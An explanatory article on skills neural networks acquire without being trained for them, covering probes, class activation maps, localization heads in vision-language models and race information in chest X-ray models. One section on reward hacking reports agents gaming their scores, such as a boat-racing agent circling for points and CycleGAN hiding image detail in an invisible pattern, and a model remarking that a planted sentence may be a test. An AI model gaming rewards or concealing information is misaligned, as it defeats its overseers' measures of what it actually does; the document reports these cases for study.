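# Detecting Skills That a Model's Training Never Asked For

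## What counts as an unrequested skill, and why training produces one

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function does well at a set task. Developers choose the task and the procedure for adjusting the numbers, but they do not write down the steps by which the model will solve the task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." After training, developers often discover abilities that were not part of the task. For example, image classifiers trained only to name an object also hold information about where it is in the picture, and language models trained only to predict the next word can do arithmetic.

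Suppose a developer wants a neural network to say whether a photograph shows a dog. The developer collects a hundred thousand photographs and pays people to attach the correct answer, called a label, to each one. The training objective is the quantity that training improves, which here is how well the network's answers match the labels. To get from a photograph to an answer, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called features, in successive layers. No one labels the features, and training changes them in whatever way improves the objective.

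A by-product skill is an ability that a model acquires in training even though no label, reward or instruction specified it. (A reward is a score that replaces labels when a model learns by trial and error, as in a game.) For the dog network, telling poodles from terriers and locating the dog in the frame would both be by-product skills. Recognising dogs would not be, even if the network found an odd way to do it.

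### What the objective leaves open

An objective sets a minimum for what the features must contain, but no maximum. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) makes this exact. The features h(X) of a photograph X are Bayes-sufficient if there is some final step c for which c(h(X)) is the best possible answer on practically every photograph. The best answer depends on the loss, the penalty that training attaches to wrong answers. The features are Bayes-minimal if they contain only the information needed for that answer. If h(X) is sufficient, then adding a further fact V about the photograph, such as the breed, gives features (h(X), V) that are also sufficient, because c can ignore V. A network that records breeds and one that does not can therefore reach the same score, and the objective alone gives no reason to prefer either.

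What training asks for depends on the loss as well as the labels. Suppose one photograph has a 55% chance of showing a dog and a much clearer one has a 95% chance. If training only counts right and wrong answers, the network's features can be the same for both photographs, since "dog" is the best answer to each. But training usually scores the probability that the network reports, which requires the features to differ. A developer who chose that scoring rule for convenience has in effect also asked for a measure of how clearly the dog is visible.

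This explains why unrequested information may stay in the features, but not why a network would pick it up. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) offers evidence on that question from real photographs. Mehta and Bonner took ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and replaced the categories with between 2 and 64 broad classes. With eight classes, a label supplies at most three bits of information about an image. They trained networks from scratch on these labels and tested whether the features grouped 1,854 kinds of object the way people do. The human groupings came from 4.7 million trials in which participants picked the odd one out of three pictures. The eight-class network agreed with people better than the same network trained on all 1,000 categories, and better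 than every large pretrained model in the comparison. Its features separated animals, food and vehicles into distinct clusters, though no label had named those groups.

The broad classes came from splitting up the features of an already trained network, so the labels may have carried over some of what that network had learned. Mehta and Bonner therefore repeated the test with eight handmade classes, each a combination of natural or artificial, large or small, and indoor or outdoor. The result was slightly weaker but still beat the 1,000-category network on human similarity. Classes based on raw pixel statistics did badly. So a crude label can be enough if it marks a meaningful distinction. "Dog or no dog" is cruder still, carrying one bit at most and putting cats and lorries in the same class. The result makes it plausible that the dog network has rich features, but doesn't prove it.

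### Carried, used, shown

Saying that a model "knows" something unrequested can mean that it carries the information a skill needs, uses this information, or shows the skill in its behaviour, and each claim needs its own evidence. The distinction draws on Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026). *Use and usability* compares what neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists mean by a "representation".

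A model carries the information if someone can read it from the features. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the information from the model's frozen features. To probe the dog network for position, a researcher would run photographs through it, save the features, train the probe to predict from them whether the dog is on the left or the right, and check the probe on new photographs. The probe has to be small. Strictly speaking, the photograph already contains all the information about it that the features could, so a layer can only make that information easier to read. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity in a form that only heavy further processing can extract. A large probe could do such processing itself and, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns, "learn the task" that the researcher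 meant to find in the model.

Probe scores also need a baseline, which is the score a test would give if the model had not learned the skill. Sevetlidis took a network already trained on ImageNet, trained it to sort photographs of living things into 40 biological families, then probed its features for species. The probe picked the right species out of 277 for 42.9% of test photographs, compared with 4.9% for a network with random weights and 46.2% for the original ImageNet network. Training on families therefore added no species information that the probe could find, and removed a little, though a comparison with the random network alone would have suggested a large gain. In a simpler experiment with artificial data, a probe read an unrequested five-valued variable from a trained network with 31.3% accuracy. That beats the 20% expected from guessing, but an untrained network gave 34.7%, so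 the result is not evidence of a by-product skill.

Many studies report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other. If nine photographs in ten show no dog, a classifier that always answers "no dog" is 90% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.

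A model uses information if altering that information in the features alters the output. Testing this requires an intervention, because a probe can succeed even if the model ignores what the probe reads. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small networks that process strings of brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, yet deleting that information had almost no effect. Cutting the single internal link to the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse. These networks had only two layers, and the experiment doesn't show whether larger ones behave the same way.

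A model can also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that some middle-layer features influenced the count even though probes could barely read it there. Probes could read the count from final-layer features, but those features had no influence on it. Interventions have limits too. Researchers often "steer" a model by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its features, and Barez and colleagues caution that a single change of this kind can disturb several features at once. A changed output is therefore evidence of influence, but it doesn't establish the mechanism.

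A model shows a skill by performing it, so the evidence is a test of behaviour. But a model's features can hold a lot of information that never affects its behaviour. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists a finding that probes recovered the correct answer from language models whose written answer was made up. The dog network is an extreme case because neither of its two possible outputs can express a position. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small set of examples, could change that by adding an output for position. Baker and colleagues point out that such reuse only requires the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original model ever used it. That is a good reason to care about information that a model carries but doesn't use. If the dog network then learned positions better than an untrained network given the same examples,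 the gain would be transfer, which is improvement on one task that results from training on another.

A language model that fails a test may still have the skill, and a better prompt may be enough to reveal it. Elicitation is any effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, whether by prompts, tools or fine-tuning. According to an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics with no further training.

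### Four ways such skills arise

Some unrequested skills help a model meet its training objective. A network that must spot a small dog in a crowded street does better if its features respond to the part of the image containing the dog. Class activation maps, which highlight such regions, show that the features of real classifiers do this.

Other unrequested skills detect a cue that correlates with the label. If most dogs in the training photographs stand on grass, recognising grass improves the model's score.

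Broad training data can also contain a skill implicitly. Internet text includes many sums, so learning to add helps a model predict the next word.

Competition or a varied environment can also reward a skill indirectly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents rewarded only for winning at hide-and-seek learned to barricade rooms with blocks.

Each of these causes suggests a different experiment for removing a skill. Adding photographs of dogs on sofas to the training data should make grass less useful for recognising dogs. A skill that is a step towards the objective is harder to remove without hurting performance on the task. For skills that come from broad data, the direct experiment is to change the data. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained three language models of 6.9 billion parameters each on differently filtered text, and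 showed that filtering could remove knowledge used as a stand-in for dangerous biology. They also describe work with artificial data in which the arrangement of the data mattered more than its content. Networks learned to pick up a new task from examples in their input only when training items came in bursts and many classes were rare. A skill can therefore come from the statistics of the data even when no single example demonstrates it.

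### Reward hacking and emergence

Reward hacking happens when an agent finds what Dharna and colleagues call "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". The term describes how a model meets the task it was set. Dharna and colleagues sort 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented from the researchers' own accounts, into "five somewhat overlapping categories". Their collection shows how far reward hacking and by-product skills overlap and how they differ.

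In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon indefinitely, hitting targets that kept reappearing, and outscored human players by 20% on average without finishing the race. The agent was gaming the score, but the score directly rewarded hitting targets, so this involved little or no by-product skill. The language model Claude 3 Opus showed a by-product skill without gaming. Researchers at its developer, Anthropic, planted a sentence about pizza toppings in a pile of unrelated documents and asked the model about toppings. The model did the task properly and found the sentence, but it also remarked, without being asked, that somebody might have inserted it as a joke or a test.

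CycleGAN, a system that translates pictures from one style to another, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into the original photographs. A map holds too little detail for the second step, so the network learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people cannot see. Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph, although the map showed plain grey at that spot. No one had asked the network to hide data in pictures, and doing so also let it get around the task. Similarly, an evolutionary search for a circuit that produces a steady 25 kHz signal arrived at a radio receiver, which amplified signals from nearby computers.

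"Emergence" has two meanings, and neither is equivalent to "by-product skill". In the broad sense, as CSET explains, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because developers design only the network's structure and training algorithm. That would include the dog network's ability to recognise dogs. In the narrower sense, emergent abilities are those that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow, such as three-digit addition, though researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are. A by-product skill, however, can grow gradually, and it can appear in a small network.

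### When the training data is nearly everything

The definition is easy to apply to the dog network but much harder for a language model trained on a large share of the internet. The data may include chess games, legal advice and Portuguese, and it is unclear whether the developer asked for the model to learn those. If choosing the data counts as asking for everything in it, no skill would ever be a by-product.

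A workable test is whether developers specified the skill in the objective, the labels or the selection of the data. An objective of predicting the next word specifies none of the skills above, and neither does a rule that admits any public web page. A developer who adds a set of mathematics problems has requested mathematics, as has one who rewards correct solutions after the first stage of training. Developers now routinely reward correct solutions in mathematics and programming, so those abilities in current models are mostly requested. A skill that developers hoped for but did not specify is still unrequested. For example, the hide-and-seek researchers wanted inventive use of objects but did not include it in the reward.

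Whether a skill counts as unrequested can depend on where training began. If a dog network trained from scratch can separate poodles from terriers, that skill is a by-product. The same skill is inherited if the developer started from a network trained on ImageNet, because ImageNet's labels already distinguish more than a hundred dog breeds. The species information in Sevetlidis's family network may also be inherited.

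Some cases are unclear. For example, a filter that favours text resembling textbooks will strengthen many skills without targeting any one of them, and reasonable people could disagree about whether those skills were requested. But if a developer filters a subject out of the data and the model turns out to be good at it anyway, the skill is plainly a by-product. Applying this test requires knowing how the developer chose the data, and outsiders often don't.

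## Object localization in models trained only to name or describe images

Localization means finding an object in an image, usually by drawing a rectangle called a bounding box around it. The standard way to teach it is to have people draw boxes on many photographs and train a model to reproduce them, which costs far more than having people name the object. In the 2010s researchers noticed that networks trained only on names could also locate what they named. Like the dog network from the previous section, these networks had no output for position, but if a network is built in a certain way, a little arithmetic turns its features into a box.

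### Class activation maps

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced this calculation. Its networks lay a coarse grid over the photograph, 14 by 14 cells in the best version, and compute about a thousand features for each cell. Feature k has strength f_k(x,y) at cell (x,y). Global average pooling then averages each feature over the grid. The paper writes this average as a sum, F_k, which differs only by a constant factor. The score for a class c is S_c = Σ_k w_kc F_k, where the weight w_kc, set by training, is how much feature k counts towards class c.

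Both steps are sums, so their order doesn't matter:

S_c = Σ_k w_kc Σ_xy f_k(x,y) = Σ_xy Σ_k w_kc f_k(x,y)

The inner sum on the right, M_c(x,y) = Σ_k w_kc f_k(x,y), is the class activation map. It gives each cell's contribution to the score, and the contributions add up to the score exactly.

For example, a 3 by 3 grid might have two features, with the class "dog" giving weight 2 to the first and weight 1 to the second.

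| Row of the grid | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 10 |
| Bottom | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 4 | 0, 3, 6 |

Feature 1 sums to 5 and feature 2 to 13, so the score is 2 × 5 + 13 = 23, which is also the sum of the map's nine cells. To get a box, Zhou and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the photograph, keep the regions above 20% of its highest value, and draw the tightest box around the largest connected region. Here the highest value is 10, so four cells exceed the cut-off of 2. Three of them touch, and the box around them covers the four cells in the lower right, leaving out the isolated 3 in the top left.

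Unlike a probe, the map has no parameters of its own to train, so it can't learn the location by itself. This makes it good evidence that the last layer carries location information. But the network's final step doesn't use that information, because shuffling the nine cells would leave the score at 23. Earlier layers may still use position, for instance to combine an ear and a snout into a head.

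### Accuracy on ImageNet

In ImageNet's localization test, a system makes five guesses per photograph, each with a category and a box. The photograph counts as an error unless one guess has both the right category and a good enough box. A box is usually good enough if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5, meaning that the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together.

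| System | Trained on boxes | Top-5 error on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| Modified GoogLeNet, class activation map, tuned choice of boxes | No | 37.1% |
| Modified GoogLeNet, class activation map | No | 42.9% |
| Earlier method based on the score's sensitivity to each pixel | No | 46.4% |

The 42.9% is a fairer measure of what the network learned from names, because the 37.1% depended on a rule for spreading the five guesses: a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely categories, and a loose box for the third. Zhou and colleagues adopted this rule because it helped on the validation images, which they could only know by using box labels. They stress that 37.1% is close to AlexNet's 34.2%, but AlexNet was an older and weaker network, and they acknowledge that a GoogLeNet trained on boxes did more than ten points better.

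Some of the localization errors occur because the model names the wrong object. On the validation images, the modified GoogLeNet had the right category among its five guesses for 86.8% of photographs, and both the right category and a good box for 57.0%. So in about two-thirds of the photographs where it named the object correctly, it also located it.

The type of pooling made some difference to localization. Max pooling keeps only the highest value of each feature, so the score in the example would be 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 and would depend on just two cells. Deleting the 3 in the bottom row would not change it. Training with max pooling therefore rewards a network for finding one distinctive part of the object, while with average pooling every part that responds adds to the score. In the experiments, the two versions were almost equally good at naming (13.2% error with average pooling, 13.9% with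 max pooling), but localization error was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling.

That gain is modest, and grid resolution seems to have mattered more. The original GoogLeNet, with a 7 by 7 grid, was better at naming (11.3% error) but had a localization error of 49.3%. A developer might choose the pooling method and grid size without considering location, yet both affect how much location information someone can later extract from the model.

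### Why names alone cannot settle the location

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, question how much of this skill a model can learn from names. They treat a photograph as a collection of small patches, each of some kind M, such as "duck's head" or "water". They imagine an ideal learner that knows p(Y=1|M), the probability that a patch of kind M comes from a photograph labelled "duck". The learner marks a patch as part of the duck if this probability reaches a threshold τ.

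Their lemma gives the condition under which some threshold τ marks every patch correctly. For practically every pair of an object patch M_fg and a background patch M_bg, the ratio p(Y=1|M_fg) / p(Y=1|M_bg) must be at least 1. If every object patch scores at least as high as every background patch, τ can go between the two groups. If a background patch outscores an object patch, any threshold low enough to include the object patch also includes the background patch.

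Some invented numbers show how this can fail:

| Kind of patch | Patches from duck photographs | Patches from other photographs | Probability of "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck's head | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| Water | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Webbed feet | 20 | 10 | 67% |

The ratio for feet and water is 0.67 / 0.80, or about 0.83. A threshold of 60% marks the water as duck, and a threshold of 90% excludes the water but also cuts off the feet.

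Choe and colleagues explain the problem by noting that duck photographs show far more water than feet, but the failure also requires that such feet appear in other photographs, of geese for example, and that water rarely does. If only ducks had such feet, all 20 foot patches would come from duck photographs and feet would score 100%. More photographs of the same sort would not change these proportions, but photographs of water without ducks would help, as Choe and colleagues suggest. Adding 800 water patches from such photographs lowers the score for water to 400 out of 1,300, or 31%, and a threshold of 50% then separates the duck from the lake.

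Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, had described the same ambiguity with trains and tracks, and with snowmobiles and snow. To resolve it, they sorted a network's intermediate features into clusters and had a person mark each cluster as object or distractor, which is information the names don't provide.

The lemma applies to methods that judge each patch by this one probability. A network with another source of information, such as a built-in tendency to favour compact shapes, could still locate the feet correctly. So where the background predicts the name this well, names alone can't explain good localization.

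### Box labels that entered through tuning

Researchers themselves turned out to be one source of extra information, because every method has settings that training doesn't determine, such as the 20% cut-off. In the worked example, a cut-off of 35% would keep only the cells with 10 and 6, which would halve the box without changing the network. Anyone who picks the cut-off by comparing the resulting boxes with the correct ones is using box labels.

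After 2015, researchers tried to make the maps cover whole objects rather than just their most distinctive parts, for instance by hiding those parts during training. The best reported accuracy (the right name and a good box on the first guess) rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a collection of bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. But the new methods also added settings that researchers had to choose. According to Choe and colleagues, one group chose its cut-off by "observing a few qualitative results", another searched a grid of values, and some compared settings on the test images.

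Choe and colleagues tuned the original method and five successors on the same small set of annotated images, and scored each at its own best cut-off. A longer version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), revises the experiments and covers three network designs and three collections of photographs. In it, the original method, class activation maps, averaged 64.5 out of 100, and the five successors averaged between 0.5 and 3.7 points less. In the first version, two successors had beaten it by 0.2 and 0.1 points. Years of reported progress had come largely from better cut-offs, unequal use of box labels and better naming.

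Choe and colleagues then trained a simple network directly on the annotated images that the other methods had used only for tuning, between 5 and 25 per category. This few-shot baseline averaged 72.3. In the first version of the experiments, it beat every other method in all nine combinations of network and collection. In the revision, they set aside some of the annotated images to tune the baseline itself, and it still beat them all in eight of the nine. On ImageNet, it needed three annotated images per category to overtake class activation maps, or about 3,000 images for the thousand categories. When annotated images are available, training on them is usually better than using them only for tuning.

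An even simpler baseline, which uses no network, is more relevant to whether the networks learned to locate objects. It places a blob in the centre of every photograph, and it averaged 50.5 because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Class activation maps scored 64.5, so the skill they reveal adds about 14 points. That gain was measured after tuning. In the first version, about two thirds of randomly chosen settings did worse than the central blob on the bird photographs. Choe and colleagues suspect that birds are a bad case because every photograph shows one, so the names provide no training signal for telling bird from background.

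Two more of their results bear on by-product skills in general. First, the measured skill depends heavily on how the features are read. On one collection, class activation maps scored 60.5, while methods based on the score's sensitivity to each pixel scored between 44.9 and 57.5 on the same trained networks. The central blob scored 46.7, so a researcher who had tried only the worst method would have concluded that the networks couldn't locate objects at all. Second, better classifiers were not always better at locating objects. Two of the successors beat the original at classification by more than two points on average but were worse at localization.

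### Outlines from training with no labels at all

DINO, which Caron and colleagues at Facebook published in 2021, trains a network without using any names for objects. The network learns to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph, with a slowly updated copy of itself providing the target. It is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and passes information between them by attention, a set of weights that determine how much each patch, or a special summary element, takes from each of the others. Caron and colleagues found that the summary element's weights in the last layer traced the outline of the main object, much more cleanly than in a similar network trained on labels.

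A plausible explanation is that the object often appears in both crops while the background changes, so features of the object make matching easier. The choice of photographs may also help, because ImageNet pictures usually have one prominent subject, and selecting such pictures provides some of the information a label would. Still, the network was trained without names or bounding boxes, which makes this a cleaner case of a by-product skill than class activation maps. Siméoni and colleagues soon used DINO's features to produce bounding boxes, again without labels.

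Later work in the same line showed that such a skill can fade. The features of individual patches were known to get worse during long training runs. An objective that doesn't reward localization does nothing to preserve it, so for DINOv3, released in 2025, researchers at Meta had to train for good patch features directly. They added a term to the objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network.

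### Localization heads in vision-language models

Vision-language models give text answers to questions about images. A typical one converts the image into a row of tokens, one per patch (576 in LLaVA-1.5), adds the tokens of the user's text, and runs the whole row through a language model. Each layer of the language model has many attention heads, and each head sets its own weights for how much a token draws on the tokens before it. The weights from text to image are sparse and noisy when averaged over all heads, but Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* that a few heads pick out the object that the text describes.

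Kang and colleagues apply two criteria to the attention weights of the text's last token, which can draw on the whole phrase. One is the attention sum, the total weight that a head gives to the image. They average it over 1,000 image-phrase pairs and discard heads below a cut-off, which eliminates most heads. The cut-off is 0.24 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

The second criterion, spatial entropy, measures how scattered the weight is. Kang and colleagues arrange the weights as a map, keep the cells above the average, and group neighbouring cells into blobs. The entropy is −Σ P_i log P_i, where P_i is the fraction of kept cells in blob i. With 12 kept cells, the entropy is 0 for a single blob, 0.69 for two blobs of six, and 2.48 for twelve separate cells.

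For each of the 1,000 pairs, they list the ten lowest-entropy heads among those remaining, then count how often each head appears on these lists. The heads that appear most often are the localization heads. To locate an object in a new image, they smooth the maps of the top three heads, add them together, keep the cells above the average, and draw a box around the largest region. None of these steps requires training or a box label.

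The main test was RefCOCO, in which a system reads a phrase such as "third from right" and must draw a box around the object it describes, with an IoU of at least 0.5. LLaVA-1.5-7B, using three attention heads, located the correct object for 86.5% of validation phrases. Shikra-7B, which uses the same type of language model but was trained to give locations, scored 87.0%. The best specially trained model in the comparison reached 92.8%, but it had 17 billion parameters.

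Three heads are enough because a single head already achieves most of the performance. On a related task, in which a separate segmentation model turns the box into an outline, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70.3 with one head, 73.1 with two, 74.2 with three, 74.1 with four and 65.4 with five. The first three seem to complement each other, and the fifth adds noise.

The method needs both criteria, attention sum and entropy, and it needs to count how often each head is selected across many examples. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 87.2% on RefCOCO, compared with 23.9% for attention sum alone and 31.3% for entropy alone. Choosing the three best heads separately for each image scored 67.4%. Counting helps because a map can be compact around the wrong object, but a head that gives compact maps for hundreds of different phrases is more likely to depend on the text.

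Tuning is an issue here too, since Kang and colleagues compared numbers of heads and amounts of smoothing on the same validation set. The effect looks small, because removing the smoothing lowered the score by 1.7 points, and using one head instead of three lowered it by a few more on the outlining task. LLaVA-1.5-7B also scored 89.8% and 80.2% on RefCOCO's two test sets.

### Region annotations in the training data

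Kang and colleagues call the heads an innate property of these models, and their method "training-free". The method itself adds no training, but LLaVA-1.5 had already been trained to give locations. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists 665,000 examples in the model's instruction data, including 86,000 from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with annotated regions, and 48,000 from RefCOCO itself. The prompts for these examples ask the model either to describe a given region or to "provide the bounding box coordinate of the region this sentence describes".

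About a fifth of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data dealt with image regions, and some of it came from the collection that Kang and colleagues used for their main test. LLaVA-1.5's training therefore asked for localization. In an appendix, Kang and colleagues concede that most models of this kind probably encode knowledge of locations, possibly because they were trained on box coordinates.

The original LLaVA offers better evidence that the heads don't depend on such requests. It scored 80.3% on RefCOCO with the same method. For its instruction data, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote conversations and descriptions from the captions and boxes in COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. The text could therefore describe positions in words, such as "to the left of the car", but this is far less direct than 134,000 examples about regions. The improvement from 80.3% to 86.5% can't be attributed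 to those examples, because LLaVA-1.5 also had higher image resolution and a different connection between its vision and language parts.

A direct test would search for localization heads in two models that differ only in the region data, to show how much the annotations contribute to those heads. Liu and colleagues trained such a pair while developing LLaVA-1.5, but in 2023 they compared the two only on general questions about images, where the region data helped a little.

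### Whether the models use what the heads carry

A head's map shows what information the head carries, but evidence conflicts on whether the model can express that information in its output. When Kang and colleagues prompted LLaVA-1.5-7B to write box coordinates itself, it was right 2.9% of the time on RefCOCOg, a version of the test with longer phrases, compared with 82.3% for the heads. But Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, got correct boxes from the same model 35.3% of the time, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their images were easier, since they kept only unambiguous objects that all their models recognised. Even so, the gap between the two results is large for a model whose training included writing boxes, and the 2.9% may partly reflect poor elicitation.

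Schaumlöffel and colleagues also intervened on the image tokens. Replacing the tokens that cover the object with an average token cut the score for boxes from 35.3% to 5.9%, while replacing the same number of random tokens barely changed it. When they copied tokens from inside the object into a ring around it, the predicted box grew to match. Shuffling all the image tokens reduced the score for boxes to 1.9%, but the score for naming objects rose from 58.1% to 62.4%. LLaVA-1.5 therefore uses position to write a box but apparently doesn't need it to name an object, much as a class score doesn't depend on the order of the cells.

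They conclude that the model determines the box from the extent of the object's tokens, regardless of how those tokens are arranged. This fits LLaVA-1.5 well, since shuffling tokens within the object made almost no difference. But the same shuffle cut the newer InternVL-3.5's score for boxes from 72.6% to 37.7%, so the arrangement matters for that model.

Several studies from 2026 intervened on attention heads. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identifies 20 "visual retrieval heads" and finds that masking them out makes the model predict a box in the wrong place. In *Look at Where You Think* (2026), removing the top four localization heads of the model Qwen3.5-4B lowered performance by 13.2 points more than removing four random heads. In *Gaze Heads* (2026), Gandikota and Bau forced selected heads to attend to a chosen panel of a comic strip, and the model described that panel 83.1% of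 the time.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested claims of this kind against stricter baselines. They used 12 methods to select the top 100 heads in the model Qwen3-VL-8B, and compared each set with at least 20 random sets from the same layers. To test whether the model needs a set, they stopped its heads from using the image and asked the model which of four things the picture showed. The largest drops in the probability of the right answer were about 12 percentage points, and came from two sets selected by their attention at the words that describe the object. Random sets had almost no effect. No set selected at the last token, the position that Kang and colleagues use, mattered more than random heads.

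This weakens but does not refute the case that models use localization heads to answer ordinary questions. Kadir and Sonntag used a different model and a different rule for selecting heads, and they tested whether the heads were needed for naming objects, not for locating them.

Their steering results are more damaging. None of the 12 sets steered answers better than random sets from the same layers. Individual random sets varied so widely, from −0.34 to +0.84 on a scale where 0 means no effect, that comparison with a single random set means little. Kadir and Sonntag point out that the experiments on gaze heads and on visual retrieval heads each used only one random set.

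Developers can also use the maps without knowing what the model does with them. Park and Han (2026), in *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, studied models that both interpret and generate images. When a prompt lists many objects, such models often leave some out or mix them up, although they can locate the same objects in a finished picture. Park and Han extracted a map for each phrase, using criteria adapted from Kang and colleagues, and trained the image generator with these maps. On a benchmark of complex prompts, one model's score rose from 11.8 to 16.1, compared with 13.0 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The model already contained the location information, but its image generator had not been making full use of it.

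## Patient attributes in models trained only to detect disease

An object's location can help a network identify it, so it makes sense that image classifiers learn something about location. It is less obvious that a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays would learn anything about a patient's race, which radiologists have no known way of seeing in an X-ray. A network that recognised race could make more mistakes for one group, and a doctor checking the same images could not tell why.

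### Networks trained to predict race

Chest X-rays contain enough information for a network to learn to predict a patient's self-reported race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks reached AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99, and a network trained on one collection scored at least 0.91 on the others.

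Gichoya and colleagues could not find out how the networks identify a patient's race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, left the AUC at about 0.95, and networks given a ninth of the image usually did almost as well as with the whole. They also did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. After training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, however, the AUC was 0.75, so diagnoses may matter more than the other tests suggest.

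These networks were trained on race labels, so recognising race was their task. It would be a by-product skill only if a network learned it from disease labels alone.

### The frozen-feature test

In *Reading Race*, a preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested for this with a probe. They trained a network to detect diseases in chest X-rays, froze its weights, and replaced its last layer, which turns features into diagnoses. They then trained only the new layer to predict race and tested it on other patients.

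Banerjee and colleagues used a DenseNet-121, which passes 1,024 features to its last layer, so the new layer needs only about 3,000 weights to predict three racial groups, compared with roughly seven million in the frozen part. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients when the frozen part had been trained on diseases, and 0.83 when it had been trained to recognise the same patient in different X-rays. The researchers had reasoned that success would suggest the networks had "implicitly learned to recognize racial information".

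Other researchers have since applied the test to larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares one such model with three radiologists on 480 X-rays. Each radiologist had over ten years of experience in chest imaging, but a new layer on the model's frozen features identified patients' demographic groups better than the radiologists did.

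The weakness of the test is that the new layer is trained on race labels, so it can succeed with any features that preserve enough of the original image.

### What untrained networks score

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed how serious this weakness is by running the test on networks that could not have learned race from disease labels. They used CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford, and got these AUCs for picking out each group:

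| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had not been trained on any medical images, but its features predicted race practically as well as those of the disease network. Even features from a network with random weights did much better than guessing, because an untrained network transforms the image in a fixed way that keeps some of the information in it.

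The disease network started from ImageNet weights, according to a follow-up by the same group, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). The ImageNet row therefore approximates the test's result before disease training, which raised the AUC by at most 0.01. The disease network carries information about race, but there is little sign that it gained this information by learning to detect disease.

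The preprint's figure of 0.86 came from a different collection, MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston. Glocker and colleagues repeated their comparison on it, and the ImageNet and disease networks again scored about the same. Some researchers still leave out the ImageNet baseline. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.77 for predicting race from a disease model's features on CheXpert, and presents this as confirmation that the model encodes demographic information without having been trained to, although an ImageNet network does just as well.

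### Why a high score does not show use

Glocker and colleagues use colours and shapes to explain what the test can and can't establish. Suppose a network describes each item by two features, x₁ and x₂, and is trained to tell blue items from orange ones. The items are also either crosses or circles, but the network never gets labels for shape.

- **Scenario A:** Colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A network trained on colour has no need for x₂, so a new layer can't read shape from its features.
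- **Scenario B:** Colour and shape both depend on both features, but in different combinations. For example, an item might be orange if x₁ + x₂ is positive, and a circle if x₁ − x₂ is positive. A new layer can read shape perfectly, although knowing the shape is no help in predicting the colour.
- **Scenario C:** Colour and shape go together, and the same combination of features predicts both. Whatever separates the colours also separates the shapes.

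A low score on the frozen-feature test points to scenario A, while a high score is compatible with both B and C. C is the only scenario in which the network's answers might depend on shape. Glocker and colleagues compare the test to a medical one with "100% sensitivity but unknown specificity", meaning that it would catch every case of use but could also raise any number of false alarms. The ImageNet network is probably an example of scenario B, since the features it learned for telling cats from lorries are also useful for race.

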